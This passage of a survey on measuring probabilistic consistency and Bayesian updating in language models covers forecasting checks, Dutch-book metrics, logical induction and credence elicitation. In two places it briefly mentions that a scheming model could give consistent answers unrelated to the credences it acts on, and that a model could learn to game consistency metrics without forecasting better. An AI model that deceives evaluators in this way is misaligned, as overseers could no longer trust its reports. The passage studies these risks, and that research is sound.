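The same formula gives 0.057 for credences of 0.89 and 0.01, more than five times as much. Paleka and colleagues count a set as a failure if the metric is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster whose probabilities for two rival parties winning an election add up to 110%. The forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores about 0.07 on the conditional check, seven times the threshold.

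### The frequentist metric

Even a good forecaster has slightly noisy credences. The frequentist metric measures whether an inconsistency is too large to be sampling noise. For example, a forecaster might run an accurate simulator of the world 400 times and report how often each event happens. If an event's true probability is P, the variance of the report is P(1 − P)/400. Reports about A and not-A from separate sets of 400 runs would usually sum to nearly 1, but rarely to exactly 1.

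For negation, the metric is

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / √( P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model is certain. A set fails if the result is above 0.129, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time. Credences of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.143 and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 just pass. The other nine checks also divide a gap from consistency by the expected noise.

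### Consistency and accuracy on resolved questions

Paleka and colleagues tested 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran several both with and without written reasoning before the answer. They gave most forecasters 500 sets of questions for each check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets from forecasting sites and the conditional check on 41%.

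The base questions had resolved, so the researchers could also compute Brier scores. They left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% to everything (a score of 0.25), because including them would have made consistency look like a better predictor than it is. The next table gives correlations between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. A positive number means more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

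| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The frequentist metric had higher correlations for all ten checks together, at 0.85 and 0.66. The two conditional checks were the best predictors overall. This makes some sense, because a forecaster can't pass them by staying near 50%. It has to judge how events are related. Negation, the easiest check to explain, predicted accuracy in one set of questions, but its correlation had the wrong sign in the other.

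Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The researchers also correlated Brier scores with error rates on part of MMLU, an exam benchmark. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for questions from news. Consistency predicted forecasting accuracy a little better than exam results did, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because there were at most 15 forecasters and several were the same model with a different prompt.

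### Adjusting forecasts to remove arbitrage

The trader's new prices are a consistent set of credences, 0.55 and 0.45 in the example above. Paleka and colleagues used this to build a forecaster that corrects itself. It takes a question, generates related ones, gets a credence for each from a base model, and replaces the base model's original answer with the trader's price.

This doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a question, averaging each answer with the next gives roughly 0.55 and 0.65 for the first two, which still disagree. For negation and paraphrase, the researchers therefore repeated the process on its own output up to four times. For expected evidence, they added up to four new related questions, one at a time. The base model was GPT-4o mini, and the results below are for news questions after four rounds. Lower is better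 in every column.

| Adjustment | Arbitrage on the adjusted check | Arbitrage on the conditional check | Average of all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
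| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every adjustment improved consistency on the check it targeted. But removing almost all the arbitrage on the negation check doubled the arbitrage on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate.

This result is compatible with the theorem that for any inconsistent set of credences, some consistent set is more accurate whatever happens. The theorem covers the set as a whole, and the researchers scored only the original question. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to A and 0.4 to not-A, and the adjustment changes these to 0.71 and 0.29. If A is true, the forecast of not-A improves, but the forecast of A, the only one scored, gets worse. If GPT-4o mini is less accurate on negated questions than on ordinary ones, combining the two will tend to make its answers to the ordinary ones less accurate, which could explain the result.

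Adjusting for expected evidence looks more promising, since it reduced average arbitrage on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy. However, Paleka and colleagues report no reliable improvement in accuracy from their adjustments. The gain may have come simply from considering a related question, and they suggest comparing the method with a model that thinks about such questions before answering. They also warn that a model could learn during training to do well on the consistency metrics without forecasting any better.

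Conversely, there is some evidence that practice at forecasting improves consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on forecasting questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The researchers then ran the ten checks on questions that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but results on the negation check got worse. By the frequentist metric, the overall improvement was only 4%.

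### A model built to give probabilities

Most language models produce text, so researchers need a way to get probabilities from them. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, instead takes a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question and returns only probabilities. TypeSafe says it trained Jev using reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether Jev's probabilities also obey the probability axioms.

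Their questions are about classification rather than the future. In 100 items, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In another 60, it reads passages from a medical study and judges whether the answer to the research question is affirmative, negative or inconclusive. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item. For each label X, the researchers asked three yes-or-no questions:

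- Is the label X?
- Is the label not X?
- Is the label one of the other two?

Each item had ten questions, including one multiple-choice question. Checking the answers for consistency doesn't require knowing the right label. For example, the probabilities for "X" and "not X" must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities for the three labels.

For comparison, Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. They took its probabilities from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" rather than "no", and separately had it write its probabilities as numbers.

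| Result on 480 pairs of "X" and "not X" | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most consistent on average, though Qwen's written numbers had fewer errors above 0.1. A model that always answers close to 0 or 1 has less room for small contradictions. To account for this, the researchers compared Jev with Qwen's first-word probabilities on the pairs where both gave similar answers to "Is the label X?". On those pairs, Jev's average error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, which rules out confidence as the main explanation for the difference.

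Jev still violates the axioms, and noise does not fully explain the error. Its answers varied slightly when identical requests were repeated, but a consistent model with that much noise would have an average error of only about 0.013. The main fault is that Jev gives too high a probability to "yes" when asked about a single label. Its probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average instead of 1. In the multiple-choice format they always sum to 1, so a calibration test that used only that format would miss this bias. The errors are largest when Jev is unsure. The average error was 0.142 when its probability for "Is the label X?" was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

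Li and colleagues don't attribute Jev's better results to training for calibration, because Jev's design isn't public and they compared it with only one other model. Having Qwen write out its probabilities cut its average error by more than half, so some of the inconsistency comes from how researchers extract the credences. This raises the question of whether a language model has a single credence to measure.

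### How closely consistency follows accuracy and size

Consistency fails the independence test if it simply rises with general capability. It correlates closely with forecasting accuracy. Even the lower of the two overall correlations for the arbitrage metric, 0.49, is above the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as low.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a larger and more recent study, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a much closer match between inconsistency and forecast error. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured inconsistency as the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each unit staked, which would be 0.05 for the model with credences of 0.6 and 0.5. The Spearman correlation between this profit and the Brier score was 0.91.

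Stock returns, however, are so hard to predict that the Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100. When all the forecasters have little relevant information, careless inconsistencies probably account for much of the difference in accuracy. The correlation might well be lower on questions where some models have far more relevant information than others. Some models' training data may also have included the real returns, which would distort their accuracy scores.

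The most consistent model in this test was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It beat several newer and more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the ranking would stay the same with different prompts, but the result suggests that a developer could make a model more consistent without making it more capable in general.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used problems whose exact answers can be computed. For example, a model might read the track records of several news sources and estimate the chance that a report is true. Potash compared this direct estimate with the one implied by the model's other answers, such as how likely a source is to be careful and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful. The gap between the two estimates averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude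 Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest Claude model tested, was the least consistent of the seven models. Models that wrote longer reasoning were no more consistent.

Comparing answers from the same model holds its general capability fixed. Within every model, questions with larger gaps had larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Users could still treat a contradiction as a warning about a particular answer, even if consistency turns out to be a poor way to compare models.

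The effect of size also depends on the check. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases. *OptimismBench* also tested whether credences keep moving in the right direction as a quantity in the question grows. Opus and Haiku each failed this check about 29% of the time, and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it 33% of the time. This resembles the early result for GPT-4, which improved greatly on negation but very little on Bayes' theorem.

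Consistency correlates fairly closely with forecasting accuracy, but its link to general capability is less certain, and settling the question would require a test like the one Ren and colleagues ran on safety benchmarks. Consistency may not be a single trait, since correcting GPT-4o mini's forecasts for consistency under negation made them do worse on the conditional check. Anyone who claims to have made a model more consistent should therefore specify which checks it improved on.

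## Why consistency is hard to define for a language model

To check a model's forecasts for contradictions, researchers treat each number it gives as its credence in one definite claim. That assumption is usually harmless for a human forecaster, but a language model can give different numbers for the same claim, and it isn't always clear whether two questions are about the same claim. In addition, no reasoner with limited time can be fully consistent. A model can also score well on consistency without any good reasoning.

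### Which number is the credence?

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common ways to obtain a credence, using the example claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- Stated percentage: ask the model how confident it is and take the number it writes.
- Frequency: ask who directed the film 100 times, in separate sessions, and count how often the answer is Fincher.
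- Token probability: ask whether Fincher directed the film and read off the probability that the answer begins with "yes". A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model computes a probability for every possible next token.

Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably measures a credence. They also think the evidence that language models have credences at all is inconclusive.

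The frequency of a model's answers depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the most likely tokens dominate. If the odds of "yes" against "no" are 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are 3^(1/T) to 1 at a temperature of T. The same model would say "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, 90% at 0.5 and about 63% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 may be the least arbitrary choice, because developers typically use it in training. But even at that temperature, it isn't clear why frequencies should match credences. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should say "rain" every time she is asked for her best guess, so her frequency would be 100%.

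Using token probabilities avoids repeated sampling, but a model can agree with a claim in many ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the first word is 0.50 for "yes", 0.15 for "absolutely", 0.10 for "no", 0.15 for "probably" and 0.10 for words that don't address the question. Counting "yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50, and adding "absolutely" raises it to 0.65. If researchers also limit the total to answers that agree or disagree, leaving out "probably" and the words that don't address the question, they get 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87.

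Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend this last method. Their definition is

credence in A = probability of agreeing / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

Keeling and Street reject this kind of formula because it ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such words on purpose, because they regard them as comments on how confident the model is and want to check whether those comments match its credence.

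This definition leaves room for inconsistency. Researchers measure the credence in not-A by asking a separate question about not-A, so the two credences need not sum to 1. If they instead used the probability of "no" in reply to the question about A, the sum would always be 1 and the negation check could not detect any inconsistency.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, and that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. This is a serious gap for research on scheming, because a scheming model could give perfectly consistent answers that have little to do with the credences it acts on.

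Stated percentages are the easiest to collect, but the model picks each number by the same random process as any other word, so a single answer may be unrepresentative. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that a model's repeated judgements of the same event vary most when their average is near the middle of the scale, as people's do. One would expect this pattern if each judgement were a proportion in a small imagined sample, because the variance of such a proportion, p(1 − p)/n, is largest at p = 0.5. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency in at least one newer model, GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar put their stock-market questions to it five times, 95% of its answers were identical all five times.

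The methods also give different results in practice. In Li and colleagues' test of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, written probabilities were much more consistent than first-word probabilities.

A model's decisions can imply yet another probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. In separate prompts, they asked the models to choose between two actions under nine sets of costs. Each set made one action worthwhile only if the outcome's probability exceeded a threshold. If a model takes that action when the threshold is 0.4 but not when it is 0.5, it is acting as though its credence in the outcome is between those values.

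Sun and colleagues found that models often reported fairly accurate probabilities but chose actions that didn't fit them. GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning reliably chose the right action when the researchers told it the probability, so its mistakes in the main test may come mostly from acting on a credence other than the one it reports. Training models to report better credences didn't necessarily improve their decisions, and training them only on decisions improved the decisions without a matching improvement in the credences.

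A model's measured consistency also depends on whether researchers ask their questions together. Andrews and Sarkar normally put each question in a separate session, to mimic users who know nothing of each other. For GPT-OSS-120B, the profit a trader could guarantee then averaged 0.002 per unit staked. When they asked all 14 questions about a stock in one query, it fell to roughly what rounding alone would produce. Asking about each event alongside its opposite also made the model more consistent, but asking about pairs of events with weaker logical links made it less consistent.

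Asking a model for related probabilities in one session tests whether it can make them consistent when it sees them together. Asking for each one in a separate session tests whether it would give consistent answers to different people, which is closer to how people use these systems. A model could do well on the first test and still do badly on the second.

A sensible response to this is to report the procedure along with the credence, and to check whether any conclusion still holds under a different procedure. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) take this approach to changes of belief. They treat their estimates of how strongly models respond to evidence as descriptions of a particular set-up rather than fixed properties of a model.

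### Are two questions the same?

A credence in an event should stay the same however the event is described. For example, the credence that a die will land on an even number should equal the credence that it will land on 2, 4 or 6. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls this requirement extensionality and treats it as a precondition for probabilistic consistency.

The probability axioms only constrain credences that rest on the same information, and the wording of a question can carry information. Suppose someone asks a model for the chance that a company's chief executive will resign this month, and the model answers 2%. In another session, someone asks for the chance that she will resign this month and face fraud charges, and the model answers 3%. These answers may be consistent, even though a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Few people would ask the second question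 unless they suspected fraud, so the question is some evidence of trouble at the company. After reading it, the model may have rightly raised its credence in a resignation to 5%, which is higher than the 3% it gave the conjunction.

Researchers can reduce this problem by telling the model that a program generated the questions, and by making sure every prompt carries the same hints. Andrews and Sarkar did something similar by adding an irrelevant note to every question about a stock, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Even if a model treated the coffee as evidence about the stock, all its credences should have shifted together and stayed consistent. But most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, the worst by about a factor of ten.

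One of the notes with the largest effects is a poor test, though. It said that the person's gut feeling was a probability of "around 70%". Because it was attached to every question, it implied a 70% chance for each event and also for its opposite, so a model that gave the note any weight would become inconsistent for an understandable reason. The notes about the coffee and the phone battery don't have this problem.

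Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that ordinary training rewards models for treating wording as evidence when it isn't. Suppose half the training text comes from authors who assert A and half from authors who deny it. Those who assert it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it do so 20% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text would give A a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. These probabilities correctly predict whether the text will assert A. But a user's choice of style isn't evidence about A, and a trader could buy a bet on A from the model at 0.20 in an informal context, sell it back at 0.80 in a formal one, and keep 0.60 whether or not A is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

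Hofweber and colleagues think consistency is not a standard that a model trained only to predict text ought to meet, because its task is to match that text, which is full of contradictions. Further training for truthfulness changes this by adding a second, conflicting task. When the model then contradicts itself, researchers can't easily tell whether it reasoned badly or learned its contradictory training text well.

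Dragonevskiy tested whether small open models gave the same answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average guaranteed profit from betting against the model was 0.15 per unit staked, which corresponds to a gap of 0.30 between the two answers. The gap was 0.04 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.13 for one with 7 billion, so larger models weren't reliably more consistent. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about which mountains are higher and which rivers are longer, apparently because it was unsure of those facts.

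These results come from an unplanned analysis, done after the planned measure found almost no inconsistency in any of the models. Faulty elicitation can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. Dragonevskiy had to discard an entire early run because the Cyrillic letter labelling one of the answers was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed many answers.

Dragonevskiy proposes that whoever deploys a model should declare in advance which differences in wording shouldn't affect its answers, and test consistency only across those. The definition of consistency then depends partly on a decision about what the model is for. That seems unavoidable, since a model built to imitate different authors should change its answers with the style, but one that gives medical advice shouldn't.

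### Nobody knows every logical consequence

The probability axioms require a reasoner to be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a logical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would say 10%, and could improve on that by doing more arithmetic, without observing anything new.

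One response is to apply the requirement only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues list the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote about the problem in 1967, among those who proposed this. On this view, a mathematician who has seen a proof that A implies B shouldn't give A a higher credence than B, but it wasn't an error to do so before the proof existed. This is close to how people judge each other's reasoning. But it leaves open what her credences should be before the proof, so she could be 99% confident that the digit was a 7, for no reason, without breaking any rule.

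Garrabrant and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a criterion they call logical induction. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market:

1. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A slow deductive process publishes more proofs as the days pass.
3. Traders see the prices and buy or sell shares at them.

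A trader exploits the market if she can make unlimited profit at limited risk. More precisely, the value of her holdings, assessed in every situation that the proofs so far haven't ruled out, must have a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, she gains 50 cents on every further share, and she has risked only the money she spent before then.

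The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion is weaker than the usual Dutch Book condition, under which no trader, efficient or not, should be able to guarantee a profit. So a trader who could beat the market only by proving an extremely difficult theorem doesn't count against the reasoner.

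Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. They also proved that the credences of any reasoner who satisfies it converge over time, and that the limits are fully consistent, with 1 for every theorem. Such a reasoner can also become confident in theorems before they are proved. If there is an efficient way to write down a sequence of theorems, the reasoner's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if each theorem is very hard to prove and the proof won't be found for centuries. And if the digits of pi are as unpredictable as they look, its credence on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

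All these properties concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly the properties emerge are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. A reasoner could set nonsensical prices for a million days and still satisfy the criterion, as long as its later prices were good enough, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. So no finite set of forecasts could show that a language model violates the criterion.

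To test models in practice, researchers need a consistency requirement whose violations they can find quickly. Checking a large set of credences for complete consistency is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is always fast. Dragonevskiy allows traders to bet only on small groups of logically related claims, such as a claim and its negation, or a conjunction and its two parts. Checking stays manageable if the groups have a fixed maximum size.

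Checking only small groups of credences misses some contradictions. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each vote yes or no, and a model is 90% confident that Ann and Bob will vote differently, 90% confident that Bob and Carol will, and 90% confident that Ann and Carol will. Any two of these credences are consistent with each other. But at least two of the three people must vote the same way, so at most two of the three predictions can be true. Consistent credences in them can therefore sum to at most 2, and the model's sum to 2.7. Missing this contradiction is more forgivable than giving A and not-A probabilities that sum to 1.10. A measure can reflect that difference by counting how many credences have to be considered together to reveal the contradiction.

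### Consistency is cheap

A model could pass any consistency check by giving credence 1 to everything true in one definite imagined world and 0 to everything false in it. Andrews and Sarkar's example is a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Dragonevskiy's experiments suggest that training can make a model consistent without making it accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions, and added a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make by betting against its answers to negated and reformatted questions. On new questions, the median gap between P(A) + P(not A) and 1 fell from 0.47 to less than 0.01. But in two of the four runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required chaining several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that models collapsed either by giving everything a probability of 0.5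 or by becoming confident and self-consistent whether or not their answers were true.

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty based on the Brier score for claims with known answers. This mostly fixed the problem. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard set in advance, and average accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without the penalties. Rewarding consistency seems much safer when combined with a reward for being right.

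A good consistency score can mean little, even when a model has had no special training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median inconsistency close to zero on the measure Dragonevskiy had planned to use, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers, including answers about fictional people and places.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and repair its output with a separate program, called a wrapper, as Paleka and colleagues did for GPT-4o mini. Dragonevskiy tried this on a model without the extra training by moving its credences to the nearest consistent set. Accuracy on negation pairs rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, but accuracy on pairs of reworded questions fell from 50.0% to 46.8%.

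A wrapper like this could help someone who needs to place bets, but it doesn't change how the model reasons. Any plans the model makes still use its original credences, so a developer who installed the wrapper would have no reason to expect the model to do better research or behave more safely.

Consistency scores are more informative when researchers publish them with accuracy and some measure of how far the credences stray from 50%. Testing for contradictions that the training didn't target also helps. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, the model became more consistent about chains of comparisons (if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C), which no penalty had covered. Average inconsistency on these chains fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, whereas ordinary training on facts raised it to 0.020. The model and the numbers are tiny, but the results suggest that the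 training did more than correct the answers it targeted. A wrapper that only made each claim fit its negation could pass the same test only by chance.

### Degrees of inconsistency

*From Prompts to Posteriors* uses Dutch Books only to check whether an inconsistency exists. Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the guaranteed profit per unit staked, also shows how large the inconsistency is.

In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on each of the three claims is certain to make about 0.0111. The smallest change that makes the credences consistent is also 0.0111 each (to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056). The guaranteed profit per unit staked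 always equals the distance to the nearest consistent set of credences, when distance means the largest change to any single credence.

Other measures can rank the same models differently. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric, for example, penalises some gaps more than others of the same size. Andrews and Sarkar's measure never falls as researchers ask more questions, so scores from question sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

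The philosopher Julia Staffel and the computer scientist Glauber De Bona have asked why a reasoner who will never be fully consistent should try to become less inconsistent. Showing that full consistency is best doesn't answer this, because getting closer to it might bring no benefit. In a 2017 paper, they showed that with suitable measures of inconsistency and inaccuracy, certain ways of becoming less inconsistent always make a reasoner's credences more accurate, even if she never becomes fully consistent.

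Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A illustrate this. The table gives the sum of the two Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Credences in A / not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.50 (original) | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.575 / 0.475 (halfway) | 0.406 | 0.606 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Moving to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the score whether A is true or false. Moving only halfway there also improves it in both cases, even though the credences still sum to 1.05. The credences in the last two rows are perfectly consistent, but moving to them isn't guaranteed to improve the score. Probably the most natural repair is to keep the credence in A and set the other to 1 minus it, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. This makes the score much better if A is true and much worse if A is false.

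Geometry explains the difference if we treat the two credences as the coordinates of a point. The truth is at (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if A is false, and consistent credences lie on the straight line between those two points. The summed Brier score is the squared distance to the truth. Moving from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) takes the point to the line at a right angle, which brings it closer to both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the score falls by the square of the distance moved, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, whichever end is the truth. Any other move to the line also shifts the point along it, towards one end and away from the other. Only consistent pairs with a credence in A between about 0.547 and 0.552 score better than the original pair whether A is true or false.

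The same reasoning works for any number of claims. Dragonevskiy shows that it also works if the correction enforces only the rules about small groups of claims, the only ones anyone can check in practice. The argument assumes that accuracy is the goal, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models trained for truthfulness, not to pure predictors of text.

### Should a model always be consistent?

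The case for consistency looks weaker when a model gives moral verdicts. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) report in *SaGE* that even the best language models of the time were morally inconsistent, and they treat this as a reason to question the models' reliability. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues disagree with this general attitude in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and desirable. They still want consistency to be the default, but would let a model depart from it if the model has recognisable moral or contextual reasons and makes them transparent. They think recent benchmarks that treat moral consistency as good without qualification are misguided and may do harm.

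Someone may believe that people should keep their promises and help strangers in danger, without a general rule for which comes first. Her verdicts about particular cases may not be perfectly consistent. She could fix this by giving up one of the two principles, but that would probably make her a worse person.

Very little of this carries over to credences about facts. The accuracy argument shows that for any inconsistent credences about rain tomorrow, some consistent ones would be more accurate whether or not it rains. A similar argument is available for moral verdicts only if moral claims are true or false in the way that claims about rain are, which philosophers dispute. Queloz (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in which all true things are connected. That is plausible for physics and geography, and gives some reason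 to expect accurate beliefs about them to fit together, but it is much less clear that moral truths form such a web.

Moral verdicts usually depend on facts as well. Suppose a model tells a worried parent that a drug is too dangerous to use, and tells a libertarian asking about the same patient that people should be free to take it. The different verdicts might be a reasonable response to their different values. But if the model also gives the parent a 10% chance of serious side effects and the libertarian a 1% chance, it has misled at least one of them. A benchmark that recorded only the verdicts would miss this. Researchers who accept some moral inconsistency should still check the factual credences behind it.

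If moral claims have truth values, a model can have credences in them, and the accuracy argument applies to those credences too. They should therefore satisfy the probability axioms even when the model is unsure about morality. For example, a model could reasonably be 60% confident that breaking a certain promise is wrong, but it should then be 40% confident that it isn't.

Stenseke and colleagues' demand for transparency is worth adopting, however. Suppose one argument leads a model to a credence of 0.6 in A, and another leads it to a credence of 0.5 in not-A. At least one of the arguments must be wrong. Moving to 0.55 and 0.45 would guarantee a 0.005 improvement in the model's accuracy score but would hide the conflict from readers. A researcher who saw both numbers and both arguments might find the mistake, and correcting it could easily improve the score by far more. So it can be reasonable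 for a model to leave its credences inconsistent for a while, as long as it points out the inconsistency. The credences would still contain an error, though, whereas Stenseke and colleagues think that some moral inconsistency is not an error.

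## Measuring and training Bayesian updating

A model's credences can be consistent both before and after it reads some evidence, yet change by the wrong amount. To test for this, researchers put the evidence in the prompt and compare the change in the model's credence with the change that Bayes' theorem prescribes. The prescribed change depends on the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Some researchers take the likelihoods from the model itself, and others build an artificial task in which they know the correct ones. A model that misjudges the strength of evidence can do well when tested against its own likelihoods but badly against the correct ones.

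### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, take every probability from the model. In one of their examples, the text opens with a remark about literary styles, and the model has to continue the sentence "My favourite author is". The researchers compare two continuations, Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The evidence is another sentence, "I prefer reading social observers". They obtain three ratios from separate copies of the model:

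- The prior ratio is the probability of "Jane Austen" divided by the probability of "William Shakespeare" when the text doesn't contain the evidence.
- The likelihood ratio is the probability of the words "social observers" in a text that has already named Austen, divided by their probability in a text that has named Shakespeare.
- The posterior ratio compares the two names again, in a text where the sentence about social observers comes first.

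By Bayes' theorem, the posterior ratio should equal the prior ratio times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives

expected update = log(likelihood ratio)

observed update = log(posterior ratio) − log(prior ratio)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across many such comparisons. In an invented example, the prior ratio is 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 6, so the expected update is log 6, or 1.79, and the posterior ratio should be 6 to 4 in favour of Austen. If the model ends up rating the two names equally, its observed update is log 4, or 1.39, which is too small.

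Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write the test material. It covers ten categories, each with at least five names, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening remarks, and yields 6,460 comparisons.

They chose a correlation over the average squared gap between expected and observed updates because the squared gap is easy to game. A model that gave every token the same probability would have expected and observed updates of zero, and so a perfect score. They suspect that a similar bias against confident predictions explains why Fluri and colleagues saw so little improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on Bayes' theorem. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved a tenth of the right distance would have a coefficient of 1. To see whether updates are large enough, one also needs the slope of observed against expected updates, which would be 1 for a perfect reasoner.

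The researchers tested base models from five families. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
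| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

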